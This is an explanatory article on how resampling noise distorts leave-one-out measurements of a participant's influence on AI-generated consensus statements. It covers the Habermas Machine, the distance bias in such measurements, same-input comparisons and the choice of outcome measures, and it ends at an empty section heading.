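# Sampling noise in leave-one-out regeneration of AI consensus statements

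## How AI consensus statements are generated and what removing one opinion is meant to show

An AI consensus statement is a text that a language model writes to express common ground among the written opinions of a group. Researchers have tried such systems in small discussion groups and in an online citizens' assembly. Each person writes a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and the group receives one paragraph meant to be acceptable to most of them. A participant may want to know what her own paragraph contributed. A common way to find out is to remove her paragraph, generate the statement again and compare the two texts.

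In an invented example, a system writes a consensus statement from five people's opinions, and the statement recommends keeping the voting age at 18. The organisers then run the system without one participant's opinion. The new statement supports a trial of voting at 16 in local elections, so they tell her that her opinion made the difference. A colleague then reruns the system with all five opinions and gets a third statement, which recommends better civics teaching and hardly takes a side on the voting age. The first and third statements differ even though they are based on the same opinions, so the organisers cannot tell whether the earlier change came from removing her opinion or was the kind of change that occurs whenever someone reruns the system.

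A run is one complete pass through the system, from the opinions to one final statement, including any choice among candidates. A full-input run uses every participant's opinion, and a removal run leaves out one named participant's. Resampling noise is the difference between runs that is due to chance in generation and would appear even with identical inputs. The organisers compared one full-input run with one removal run. Their colleague's extra run showed that resampling noise alone could change the recommendation.

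### From opinions to one statement

The best documented system of this kind is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of it with 5,734 participants in the United Kingdom. The machine grew out of a system presented in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022). Both systems came largely from Google DeepMind. In each, one model writes candidate statements, another predicts what each person will think of them, and a rule uses the predictions to choose a winner.

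In the 2022 system, groups of four or five people each wrote between 10 and 200 words on a political question. The software put the question and the opinions into a prompt for Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that the team had trained further on statements earlier participants had rated highly. Chinchilla produced 16 candidate consensus statements. The software shuffled the opinions for each candidate to make the candidates more varied and reduce the effect of the order.

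A reward model then predicted how much each person would agree with each candidate, making 80 predictions for five people and 16 candidates. It was a second language model with a final layer that outputs a single number instead of text. For each prediction, its input was the question, one person's opinion and one candidate, whereas the writing model's prompt had contained all the opinions.

The last step reduced each candidate's five numbers to one. Bakker and colleagues used a family of social welfare functions, formulas from welfare economics that turn individual utilities u₁, …, uₙ into a score for the group:

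W = [ (1/n) · Σ uᵢ^(1−α) ]^(1/(1−α))

The parameter α sets how much extra weight the group score gives to the people who like a candidate least. At α = 0 the score is the plain average, and as α grows without limit it approaches the score of the least satisfied person. At α = 1, where the formula is undefined, the geometric mean is used instead. The candidate with the highest group score became the statement. The main experiments used the plain average, and the team found no reliable difference in participants' ratings between it and more egalitarian settings.

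The 2024 system, the Habermas Machine, kept the two models but replaced score averaging with a simulated election. It converts each person's predicted scores into a ranking of the candidate statements, and every participant's vote has equal weight. Averaging assumes that one person's strength of preference is comparable with another's. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) call that assumption questionable and add that it may give people an opening to exaggerate. The election uses the Schulze method, which counts how many voters prefer each candidate in every pair. A candidate can beat a rival directly or through a chain of pairwise victories, and a chain is only as strong as its weakest victory. The designers wanted to prevent near-identical candidates from splitting the vote. *habermas machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong,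 gives robustness to strategic voting as another reason for the choice.

The number of drafts generated for each statement depends on the version of the system. According to *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026), each simulated election in the 2024 machine had 16 candidates, and only the winner was kept. The real participants then ranked four such winners, so each choice drew on 64 drafts. The 2026 account by Tessler and colleagues gives 32 candidates as its example. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) reports tests of a Habermas-style pipeline with 1 to 50 candidates and no clear improvement as the number rose. The number of candidates is part of the system, so a removal run meant to measure influence has to use the same number as the full-input run it is compared with.

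In the full 2024 procedure, participants also wrote critiques of the winning statement, the machine produced revised statements from the opinions, the critiques and the earlier winner, and participants ranked again. These human steps cannot be replayed on a computer. If a removal run yields four new statements, the participants have never ranked them, and the existing critiques concern a statement that the removed person's opinion helped to shape. An auditor working afterwards can usually regenerate only the automatic part, from the prompt to the winner of the simulated election.

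### Why the same opinions give different statements

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far, and the software then picks one. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. Both the 2022 system and the Habermas Machine generate their candidates by sampling.

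Temperature and top-p are the usual settings for drawing a token. With temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely, and a temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Top-p sampling, also known as nucleus sampling, excludes the least likely tokens by drawing only from the smallest set whose combined probability exceeds p. Bakker and colleagues used a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.8. The table below applies several settings to invented probabilities for the word that follows "We believe that the voting age should".

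| Next word | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1, top-p 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| remain | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| be | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| stay | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| not | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0 |

Greedy decoding would always choose "remain". Under the 2022 settings, somewhat more than a quarter of drafts would use "be" instead, and "the voting age should be" can easily continue with "lowered", while "the voting age should remain" cannot. The probability of each later word depends on the words before it, so one early draw can change the rest of the paragraph.

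The probability of a whole statement is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given what came before:

P(statement | prompt) = p(token 1 | prompt) × p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

The Habermas Machine's statements averaged about 126 words in the comparison with human mediators. If a statement has 150 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9 (another invented figure, and probably a generous one), the chance of drawing exactly that text is 0.9 to the power 150, or about one in seven million. A prompt therefore determines a probability distribution over a very large set of possible statements, and each run draws one of them. Many of these statements will differ only in wording. Some may differ in what they recommend, but we can't tell how many from this calculation.

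The reward model and the voting rule need no random draws of their own, but the winning statement is still random because the drafts in the election are random. It is less clear whether the election makes final statements more alike than raw drafts. It removes drafts that the group would dislike, which should narrow the range. But when drafts with opposite recommendations are nearly tied, chance wording in one of them can decide which recommendation the group receives. The protection against vote-splitting does not help in that case, because the competing drafts really do differ. Measuring the variation for a given system and question requires a same-input comparison, which compares one full-input run with another.

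An auditor cannot simply switch the randomness off. With greedy decoding and a fixed order of opinions, all 16 candidates would in principle be the same text, so there would be nothing to choose between in the election. Fixing the seed, the number that starts the random number generator, can repeat one sequence of draws but does not narrow the distribution they come from. Tessler and colleagues (2026) treat the absence of deterministic rules as what lets language models handle such varied opinions, but also as something that can undermine the legitimacy of the output.

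### Removing one opinion

Leave-one-out regeneration means measuring a participant's influence by comparing removal runs with full-input runs. To write it in symbols one needs an outcome measure, a rule that turns statements into numbers. It might be a score from 0 to 100 for how strongly a statement favours a lower voting age. Let X be the set of all the opinions and h(X) the average score of the statements that the system produces from them. The influence of participant i is then

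Δᵢ = h(X) − h(X without i)

*llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) gives this definition for language models used in decision support, where part of the prompt is removed rather than a person's opinion. It defines h as an average over multiple draws, because two calls with the same input can return different values.

The averaging is easy to lose in practice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that full-input statements score 40 on average and statements without the participant's opinion score 46. Her opinion then moves the statement six points away from a lower voting age. A single full-input run might still score 52 and a single removal run 37, and an organiser who had only those would report a shift of fifteen points in the opposite direction. What one run on each side reveals is

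observed difference = Δᵢ + (chance deviation of the full-input run − chance deviation of the removal run)

and no amount of staring at the two texts will separate the parts. The quantity of real interest is the removal effect, the difference between the distribution of full-input statements and the distribution of removal statements on a stated outcome measure. Δᵢ is its simplest summary. It is not the only one, since an opinion could make the statements more varied and leave their average where it was.

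Removing a participant changes both the drafts and the vote. The writing model produces different drafts because her opinion is no longer in the prompt, and the count changes even for the same drafts because her predicted ranking is no longer in the simulated election. Suppose the draft with the highest average score wins, as under the 2022 rule, and five people have predicted scores of 6, 6, 5, 5 and 2 for draft A and 5 each for draft B. Draft B wins by 5.0 to 4.8, but with the same drafts and without the fifth person, draft A wins by 5.5 to 5.0. Under the Schulze method, if every voter ranks all the drafts without ties, removing one of five voters also makes an even split between two drafts possible.

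A removal run drops the participant's paragraph from the prompt and her predicted vote from the count. Deleting the paragraph but keeping the vote measures only what her words contributed to the drafting. That may be worth knowing, but the person who hears the result should know which of the two it measures.

One purpose of removing an opinion is to check whether the system treats participants equally. Equal votes in the simulated election do not guarantee this, because the votes are predictions. Tessler and colleagues point out that a reward model may wrongly predict the preferences of people from under-represented groups or people who struggle to put their views into words, so a fair count can still give an unfair result. In their 2024 study, they used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, to estimate how much weight the statements gave minority opinions. Minorities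 made up 29% of a group on average, and their opinions received a weight of 0.29 in initial statements and 0.36 in revised ones. These averages over many groups are good evidence about the system as a whole, but they do not show whether one person's opinion affected the statement for her group of five. The 2022 team came closer by leaving some opinions out and comparing the ratings of included and excluded participants, but that comparison was also an average over many people.

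The other purpose is to answer a participant who contests the result. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025), a framework for judging how democratic a decision process is, calls for a kind of equality among participants at an essential stage, records that outsiders can understand, and capable forms of accountability. An organiser who can say what the system tends to produce without a given opinion can offer that as evidence when a participant complains. An organiser who has only one regenerated statement may be reporting a chance result, and the participant cannot tell.

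*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) applies the same method to question answering. The procedure removes one piece of information, samples four answers without it, and counts how many still match the answer that the missing piece supported. Two thresholds on that count help to label the piece influential, non-influential or unscored. Anyone who tells participants about their influence on a consensus statement will need a label like "unscored" for cases in which the runs are inconclusive.

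Judging whether removing an opinion changed the statements requires some statistical terms. The standard deviation describes how far individual runs typically lie from their average. The standard error describes how far an average of several runs typically lies from the true average, and for n independent runs it is the standard deviation divided by √n. A null hypothesis is a claim of no effect that a test can reject, in this case that removing the opinion does not change the distribution of statements. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a difference at least as large as the one observed. A false positive is a finding of an effect that does not exist, as when organisers credit a participant with a change that was only resampling noise. Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size when the effect is real.

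## How much the statement changes when nobody is removed

Comparing one run on the full input with one run that leaves out a participant cannot separate the effect of the removal from resampling noise. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2024), in *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models*, call such comparisons "fundamentally flawed". How much the noise distorts the result depends on the outcome measure.

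### Why every participant gets a positive score

Resampling noise distorts a distance more than it distorts a stance score. Noise in a stance score is sometimes positive and sometimes negative, so it cancels out over many repetitions. A distance is never negative, and noise increases it on average.

Let F be the embedding of a full-input statement and R the embedding of a removal statement. Each is the average of its arm (the set of runs on one side of the comparison) plus a chance deviation:

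F = μ_F + a  and  R = μ_R + b

The squared distance between them expands to

‖F − R‖² = ‖μ_F − μ_R‖² + ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² + 2(μ_F − μ_R)·(a − b) − 2a·b

Over many pairs of runs the last two terms average to zero, the first of them because a and b each average to zero, and the other because the two runs are independent. This leaves

E‖F − R‖² = ‖μ_F − μ_R‖² + σ_F² + σ_R²

Here E is the expected value, or long-run average. The variances of the two arms, σ_F² and σ_R², are the average squared distances between an arm's statements and that arm's average. Only the term ‖μ_F − μ_R‖² comes from the removal.

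Suppose, with invented numbers, that each arm has a variance of 0.04 and that removing a participant shifts the average by a squared distance of 0.01. The expected squared distance is then 0.08 between two full-input runs and 0.09 between a full-input run and a removal run. Eight ninths of the influence the organisers would report for her would therefore appear with nobody removed, and a participant whom the system ignored completely would still have an expected score of 0.08.

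A raw distance thus gives everyone a positive influence score and understates how much the participants' influence differs. Suppose only one of the five participants has any effect, with an expected distance of 0.09 against 0.08 for each of the others. If the organisers convert these distances into shares of influence, she gets 22% and each of the four ignored participants gets 19.5%. Averaging the distances over a thousand pairs of runs does not remove this bias, because the average for an ignored participant settles at 0.08. Averaging the embeddings within each arm before measuring the distance reduces it. With ten runs in each arm, the noise terms fall from 0.08 to 0.008, and corrected distances can remove the rest. Cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two embeddings and equals 1 when they point the same way, has the same bias. For embeddings of length 1, the squared distance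 is 2 × (1 − cosine similarity), so 0.08 corresponds to an average similarity of 0.96 and 0.09 to 0.955.

Machine-learning researchers met this problem earlier in training data attribution, the study of how much one training example affects a model. They remove the example, train the model again and compare the two models. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) describes the result as "a noisy measure", because training is random, and recommends using its expected value instead. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) expresses the observed output as an expected output plus noise that averages to zero. Researchers in that field commonly average over repeated training runs, sometimes as few as five.

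*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) shows that noise can hide the effect of removing one training example. In an experiment with a small neural network, outcomes varied a great deal between training runs, and their distribution was nearly the same whichever example was missing. The correlation between predicted and actual outcomes was close to zero. Comparing averages over hundreds of seeds raised it to nearly 90%. This is only an analogy for consensus statements. One opinion out of five probably matters more than one training example, so an audit may need far fewer runs to find an effect.

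### Why the most influential participant changes from one audit to the next

Sampling noise makes rankings less reliable, even when the organisers do not care about the size of the scores. Suppose five participants have identical influence, meaning that removing any one of them leads to the same distribution of statements. Their five distances then differ only by chance, and each participant has a one-in-five chance of having the largest. If the organisers repeat the whole audit with fresh runs, the chance that the same person has the largest distance both times is 5 × (1/5 × 1/5), or one in five.

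Even when participants really differ in influence, the ranking can still be wrong. Suppose the participant with a true squared shift of 0.01 is compared with four others whom the system ignored, and single distances scatter around their expected values in a bell-shaped (normal) distribution with a standard deviation of 0.025, another invented figure. With separate runs for each comparison, she would come first in about three audits out of ten. In the other seven, the organisers would name someone who had no influence.

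Organisers can save money by comparing all five removal runs with the same full-input run, but an unusual full-input statement then inflates every score at once. If that statement's squared distance from its arm's average is 0.12 instead of the typical 0.04, the variances above give each ignored participant an expected score of 0.16, twice the usual figure, and the whole group looks influential. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* notes the same dependence when many test questions share one training run.

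Rankings from other kinds of attribution can also be unstable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) examines scores for how much each input feature contributes to a model's predictions. Across 50 models trained on the same data with different seeds, the order was unstable for 102 pairs of features (23%), and the highest rate of reversal was 0.51, about what a coin toss would give. *f-INE* (2025) reports large discrepancies between seeds in the influence scores of individual training examples. It proposes to define an example's influence by how easily the distributions of outcomes with and without the example can be told apart. Neither result comes from a consensus system, but both concern scores used to single out one contributor from many.

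### Where chance enters a run

In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) sort the causes of variation in AI agents by the layer where they enter, from token sampling to the software around the model. They stress that a small difference in one token can grow into a different action later. A consensus system has fewer layers than most agents, but chance can still enter or grow at several points.

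| Point in the run | What chance does there | What an auditor can record |
|---|---|---|
| Word sampling | Changes the wording of a draft, and sometimes its recommendation | Temperature, top-p, seed if available |
| The set of candidates | Decides which recommendations are available to the simulated election | Every draft, and the order of opinions in its prompt |
| Near-ties | Allow a small change in wording to change the winner | Predicted scores and the winner's margin |
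| Tie-breaking | Picks among drafts with equal support, if the software does so at random | Whether a tie occurred and how the software resolved it |

A near-tie between drafts magnifies the randomness already in them. Suppose one draft leads another by three votes to two, and one of its supporters has a predicted score of 5.1 for it and 5.0 for its rival. In another run, a slightly different phrase in the leading draft lowers her predicted score for it to 4.9. Her vote goes to the rival, which now wins, and the group gets a statement with a different recommendation although its members' opinions are the same.

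Some versions have further random steps. Tessler and colleagues point out that one could build a Habermas Machine from prompted chatbots instead of specially trained models. If such a chatbot samples each participant's predicted ranking, the votes will vary between runs even when the drafts are identical. Numerical differences in the computers that run a model can also change its output. A difference caused by changing the model version or prompt is not resampling noise, because the two runs no longer have the same inputs.

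### Choosing the best of many drafts

The simulated election makes final statements more alike when drafts with one recommendation always beat the others by a clear margin. Every run then ends with that recommendation, and only the wording varies.

The election can also make the statements from two full-input runs less alike. Suppose that 95% of drafts recommend better civics teaching and 5% recommend a trial of voting at 16 in local elections, and that a trial draft wins whenever the candidates include one. The chance that at least one of N candidates recommends the trial is 1 − 0.95ᴺ. The table uses only these invented figures, and counts two full-input runs as disagreeing when one recommends the trial and the other recommends civics teaching.

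| Drafts per run | Runs that recommend the trial | Chance that two full-input runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 4 | 19% | 30% |
| 16 | 56% | 49% |
| 32 | 81% | 31% |
| 64 | 96% | 7% |

The statement nearly always recommends civics teaching with one draft per run and the trial with 64. In between, the outcome depends on whether a rare but popular draft appears, and at 16 drafts two runs disagree about half the time. A same-input comparison made with 4 drafts therefore cannot replace one made with 16. The winning statements all have high predicted approval, so an auditor who looked only at approval would see little variation even when the recommendation changed between runs.

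### Published measurements

No published study appears to measure resampling noise in a deployed consensus system, although a wider search might find one. The closest work, *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, compares generation methods in the laboratory, with three seeds for each method and question. The opinions came from the Habermas Machine's public data, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, wrote the statements. The paper's prompted version of the Habermas Machine used four candidate statements and one round of critiques. The model wrote these critiques in the participants' place, which added another source of chance.

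The outcome measure was the statement's perplexity for the worst-off participant. Perplexity measures how improbable the statement is under a language model prompted with that participant's opinion, so a lower value means a closer match. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over the three seeds. "Best of four" picks the draft with the lowest perplexity for the worst-off participant, and beam search builds a statement token by token while keeping the few most promising partial texts.

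| Question | Prompted Habermas Machine | Best of four | Beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are we living in a golden age of democracy? | 10.58 ± 4.76 | 8.57 ± 1.15 | 3.22 ± 0.37 |
| Should the UK's ties to Europe be stronger or weaker? | 10.39 ± 2.14 | 6.70 ± 0.32 | 2.66 ± 0.15 |
| Is it okay to use animals for food? | 8.03 ± 1.94 | 3.77 ± 0.75 | 2.74 ± 0.25 |

On the democracy question, the standard deviation between seeds is more than twice the difference between the Habermas-style system and the best of four. However, three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation of 4.76 (a range of values compatible with the data) runs from about 2.5 to 30. The other two methods vary less, but both select text by the same score that the table reports, which makes the score more stable but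 not necessarily the content.

The number of drafts had a similar effect in a further experiment with five questions and another small model, Gemma 2 9B. For the best-of-N method, the standard deviation fell from 11.35 with one draft to 2.27 with 20, and was 2.91 with 50. The Habermas-style system showed no clear trend, with a standard deviation of 6.16 with one candidate, 8.39 with 20 and 4.51 with 50. These figures may combine differences between questions with differences between seeds, so they are weak evidence about resampling noise alone.

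The sample statements suggest that some questions allow more variation than others. On democracy, the beam search statement flatly denied that this is a golden age, while the best-of-four statement emphasised that most Western countries enjoy relatively high democratic freedom. On Europe, every method's statement favoured stronger ties. These comparisons are between methods, not reruns, but they show that the same five opinions can support statements with opposite emphases.

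Measurements of ordinary summarising are more plentiful. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, come closest to the task of summarising many people's opinions. They gave eight large models 100 records of customer feedback and asked three questions, such as what the main complaints were, requesting ten identical runs for each. Their main measure, theme churn, compares the lists of themes in two runs:

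theme churn = 1 − 2M / (K₁ + K₂)

M is the number of themes that match, and K₁ and K₂ are the lengths of the lists. Two lists of five themes with two in common have a churn of 0.6. Average churn ranged from 0.616 for Claude Fable 5 to 0.877 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, so even for the most consistent model, only about two in five themes matched between runs.

Measured churn depends heavily on what counts as a match. Bagal and colleagues treated two theme names as the same when the cosine similarity of their embeddings was at least 0.82. In a second set of runs with Claude Fable 5 on the same 100 records, churn was 0.357 at a threshold of 0.76, 0.552 at 0.82 and 0.812 at 0.90. Churn also seemed to depend on the number of records. It rose to 0.623 with 1,000 records and 0.726 with 5,000, but the last figure comes from nine valid runs and its confidence interval runs from 0.197 to 1. With Claude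 Opus 4.8 and 1,000 records, churn was 0.104 for an agent that worked from a stored list of themes and 0.765 for a single call to the model. Much of the variation thus seems to arise when a model invents its own categories, as it must when it writes a consensus statement from scratch.

*Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) supports the link with input length. Models condensed texts of 4,000 to 96,000 tokens, ten times at each length, and the summaries became less predictable in both length and content as the input grew. Five opinions of 200 words amount to perhaps 1,300 tokens, well below that range, so the finding applies more to large assemblies than to small groups.

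In *Reexamining zero-shot summarization*, Bhatnagar, Bindal and colleagues (2026) summarized single documents 100 times each, using a fixed prompt and three small models. For one news article, the average cosine similarity between two summaries by the same model was 0.82, 0.66 or 0.74, depending on the model. By the conversion given earlier, the squared distances between runs with identical input were 0.35, 0.69 and 0.51, several times the 0.08 in the invented example. Larger models may vary less, and another embedding would give different numbers.

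In tests by Bhatnagar and colleagues, the amount of variation also differed significantly from one document to another, for all three models and all three kinds of text (news, medical articles and court judgments). An auditor therefore cannot reuse a noise figure from a published study, or even one measured for the same system on another question.

### The same-input comparison

An auditor first measures the resampling noise for the specific group and question, before drawing any conclusion about a participant. The auditor runs the system several times on the full set of opinions, with fresh random draws, and compares the resulting statements. Each repetition must be a complete run. Comparing two drafts from the same run is not enough, because the simulated election chose at most one of them. The software must also generate a new statement each time instead of returning a stored one.

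The opinions, prompt, model version, sampling settings, number of candidates and voting rule all stay fixed, and only the random draws vary. If the system normally shuffles the opinions at random, it should keep doing so, since the shuffling is part of its ordinary variation. Alternating full-input runs with removal runs is sensible because, if the provider changed the model halfway through, the change could otherwise be mistaken for the effect of a missing opinion.

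For each run, the auditor keeps the final statement, the date, the model version and the items in the table of chance points above. The auditor also records failed runs. Bagal and colleagues counted invalid answers separately and did not rerun a question until it succeeded. In a consensus audit, replacing failed runs without reporting them could distort the result if one kind of statement fails more often than another.

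The auditor then applies the same outcome measure to every pair of full-input runs. Ten runs give 45 pairs. The pairs are not independent, because each run appears in nine of them and one odd statement can raise nine distances. Bagal and colleagues therefore estimated uncertainty by leaving out or resampling whole runs rather than single pairs.

Rauba and colleagues use the same design for any change to a prompt. They compare the similarities among outputs from the original prompt with the similarities between those outputs and outputs from the changed prompt. In one demonstration, they added instructions such as "Act as..." before a question. Relevant professional roles, such as medical ones, changed the answers little, while more diverse roles changed them significantly. In a consensus audit, the full-input runs correspond to the original prompt and the removal runs to the changed prompt.

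Suppose an auditor has ten full-input runs whose average pairwise squared distance is 0.08, and nine of the 45 pairs are at least 0.12 apart. A single removal run 0.12 from a full-input run is then unremarkable, since a fifth of the pairs with nobody removed are at least that far apart. If ten removal runs average 0.09 from the full-input runs, the excess over the average between full-input runs is 0.01. That excess may reflect a removal effect, but the auditor needs a statistical test to decide whether it is larger than chance would produce.

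Subtracting the same-input figure works only if the two arms vary equally, and removing a participant can change the variance. It may produce more ties, since four voters split evenly more easily than five, while the shorter prompt may make the drafts more alike. If the removal arm has a variance of 0.03 instead of 0.04, a true squared shift of 0.01 gives an expected distance of 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.03 = 0.08. This equals the same-input figure, so the participant appears to have had no influence. The auditor can guard against this by also comparing the removal runs with one another. Their average distance would be 0.06, and subtracting the midpoint of 0.06 and 0.08, which is 0.07, from the expected distance of 0.08 recovers the squared shift of 0.01.

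## Choosing what counts as a change in the statement

An auditor who has measured resampling noise can test whether removing an opinion shifted the embeddings by more than chance would. But a participant learns little from hearing that the average embedding moved by a squared distance of 0.01. She probably wants to know whether the statement would have been different without her opinion. The auditor has to turn that into a question to test with repeated runs, and then choose a scale for the answer.

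### The distribution or the published statement

Her question has two meanings. The distribution question is whether the system's statements would differ as a whole without her opinion, for example in how often they recommend something. The published-statement question is whether the one text her group received would have been different.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of full-input runs and 40% of removal runs recommend a trial of voting at 16, and that the published statement recommended the trial. Her opinion then raises the chance of this recommendation by 20 percentage points, which answers the distribution question but not the published-statement question. Imagine 100 full-input runs, each paired with the removal run that would have happened with the same luck. Sixty full-input runs and forty removal runs recommend the trial. If all forty of those removal runs are paired with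 full-input runs that also recommend it, removing her changes the recommendation in 20 of the 60 cases. If they are all paired with the other forty full-input runs, the recommendation changes in all 60. The chance that her group would have received a different recommendation without her is therefore between one in three and certainty.

More independent runs will not narrow that range, because they reveal only the two percentages. To narrow it, the auditor would have to define "the same luck" for two different prompts. Methods such as shared random numbers try to do this by using the same random draws in both runs.

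The argument for the distribution question is that its answer describes how the system treats a participant. Another auditor who repeats the measurement with fresh draws should get a similar answer, and two participants with equal influence should get similar results despite random variation in the draws. An operator also needs this answer to decide whether to change the system.

The argument for asking about the published statement is that the group received only that text, not the distribution it was drawn from. They discussed it and perhaps sent it to a council, and a participant who complains is complaining about it. She may reasonably feel that an average over statements nobody published doesn't answer her question.

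However, a "yes" to the published-statement question means less than she is likely to think. Even if the system gave her opinion no weight, deleting her paragraph would change the prompt, and a tiny shift in one token's probability can lead to a different text. The published statement would then have been different without her, although nothing she wrote affected what the system tends to recommend. Repeated runs answer the distribution question directly, so that answer makes sense as the main result of an audit, provided the auditor tells her which question it answers.

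### When the lottery is the fair outcome

The distribution question is the natural one to ask if the designers meant the random draw to be part of a fair procedure. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* describes a system of this kind, which builds a tree of possible statements and gives each complete statement a probability. Its outcome is therefore a lottery over statements. A participant's utility for a statement is the probability that a language model prompted with her opinion would write it. Her utility for a lottery is the average of these values, weighted by each statement's chance of being drawn.

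The paper's standard of fairness is the ex-ante core ("ex ante" means before the draw). A lottery p is in the core if no subgroup S of the N participants could do better with its proportional share of the probability. It fails if some subgroup has an alternative lottery p′ for which

(|S| / |N|) · Uᵢ(p′) ≥ Uᵢ(p) for every member i of S,

with at least one member strictly better off. The lottery that maximises the product of everyone's expected utilities, known as Nash welfare, is always in the core.

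Suppose three of five participants want better civics teaching and two want a trial of voting at 16, and each has a utility of 1 for her preferred statement and 0 for the other. If q is the probability of the civics statement, the product of their expected utilities is q³(1 − q)², which is largest at q = 3/5, so the trial has a 40% chance. Without one of the trial's two supporters, the product is q³(1 − q), which is largest at q = 3/4, and the trial's chance falls to 25%. Her influence is therefore 15 percentage points. She has that influence even if the draw produces the civics statement, so asking whether that statement would have changed does not measure it.

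A system that always published the majority's statement would recommend civics teaching with or without her. That outcome is outside the core, because the two supporters of the trial could use their two-fifths share to get an expected utility of 0.4 instead of 0. The paper tested for such objections in a small simulated tree. No subgroup had a valid objection to the Nash lottery at any level of polarisation, but choosing the single text with the highest total utility became much easier to object to as preferences grew more extreme.

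This guarantee covers the lottery, not the text drawn from it. For the many uses that require one statement, the paper maximises the utility of the worst-off participant, without a comparable guarantee. It also suggests that groups treat the outputs as material for discussion rather than binding decisions. The Habermas Machine's randomness has no such justification, because its probabilities result from the sampling settings and the number of candidates, and nobody set them to give a minority its share. The distribution question is still a way to describe how that system treats a participant, but a varied distribution is not in itself fair.

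### Six outcome measures

Both questions need an outcome measure. The choice matters because measures can disagree about the same texts, as three invented sentences show:

- A: "We believe that the voting age should be lowered to 16."
- B: "In our view, people should be able to vote from the age of 16."
- C: "We believe that the voting age should not be lowered to 16."

A and B are paraphrases, while A and C differ by a single "not". In the table, word overlap is the number of distinct words that two sentences share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. The overlap figures are exact, but the scores in the last four rows are invented to show what a measure should give if it works well. The endorsement scores and ratings are for a participant who supports voting at 16.

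| Outcome measure | A and B (paraphrases) | A and C (one "not") | Noise or error it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.32 | 0.92 | None from scoring, but any rewording changes it |
| Embedding similarity | High | Often about as high | Little from scoring, but wording and topic both change it |
| Stance score, 0 to 100 | 95 and 95 | 95 and 5 | The scorer's sensitivity to wording |
| Named claim: supports voting at 16 | Yes and yes | Yes and no | Borderline cases |
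| Predicted endorsement, 1 to 7 | 6 and 6 | 6 and 2 | Wrong predictions about the person |
| Rating by the person, 1 to 7 | 6 and 6 | 6 and 1 | Inattention and inconsistency |

Word overlap gives the wrong result for both pairs. It also makes resampling noise look large, since two full-input statements can make the same recommendation in mostly different words. It is useful for narrower purposes, such as checking whether a participant's distinctive phrase appears in the statement.

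Embeddings handle paraphrase better but are unreliable on negation. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) compares a sentence about fighting obesity with a near-paraphrase (reference similarity 0.96) and with its own negation. Most of the general-purpose embeddings failed to place the paraphrase much closer than the negation. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) reports the same weakness in two models that match descriptions to audio recordings. A negated description was at least as close to its affirmative version as to a paraphrase. The models also captured which sounds a description mentioned better than which it excluded. If text embeddings do the same, they may barely separate a statement that supports voting at 16 but not compulsory voting from one that supports compulsory voting but not voting at 16. Neither paper tested consensus statements, so an auditor should try such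 pairs on the embedding she plans to use.

A stance score detects the change that word overlap and embeddings can miss, but it measures only one dimension. On a question about the voting age, a statement that ignores the issue and one that balances strong arguments on both sides might both score 50. In the 2022 experiments of Bakker and colleagues, participants rated a "position statement" before they wrote their opinions. This was the question reworded as a declarative sentence, such as "We should lower the speed limit on roads". A stance score can measure how strongly the consensus statement supports a sentence of this kind. In about half of the rounds in the main evaluation, everyone in the group was on the same side of the position statement. In such a group, the score might hardly change whoever the auditor removed, even if the reasons and conditions in the consensus statement changed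 a great deal.

Checking for a specific claim can detect those changes. If a participant wrote that schools should teach civics before anyone lowers the voting age, the auditor counts how many statements in each arm recommend that order. The auditor can easily explain to her that, for example, 14 of 20 statements recommended it with her opinion and 6 of 20 did without it. The auditor must count only statements that support the claim, because a statement can also mention it to reject it. A yes-or-no result discards differences of degree, so small effects are harder to find than with a good graded score.

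Predicted endorsement estimates how much the removed person would agree with a statement. This is close to what she cares about, and the system's own reward model can supply the prediction. Bakker and colleagues found that their reward model was better at predicting which of two statements a participant preferred than six simple rules, including word overlap with the participant's opinion and choosing the longer text. But using the same model for the audit is circular, because the winning statement in a full-input run was selected partly on her predicted score, and the winner in a removal run was not. If the model's predictions for her are wrong, the full-input statements may score higher for her even though she would like them less. Using a separate model or her own ratings avoids this.

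Other ways of predicting endorsement may be weaker. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* prompted a model with a person's opinion and tested how well the probability the model assigned to a statement predicted that person's rating of it. The data came from 42 people who had each rated five statements about abortion. The correlation rose when the prompt included more of the person's opinion, but it was still fairly low when the prompt included the whole opinion.

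### Ratings by people, and models that predict them

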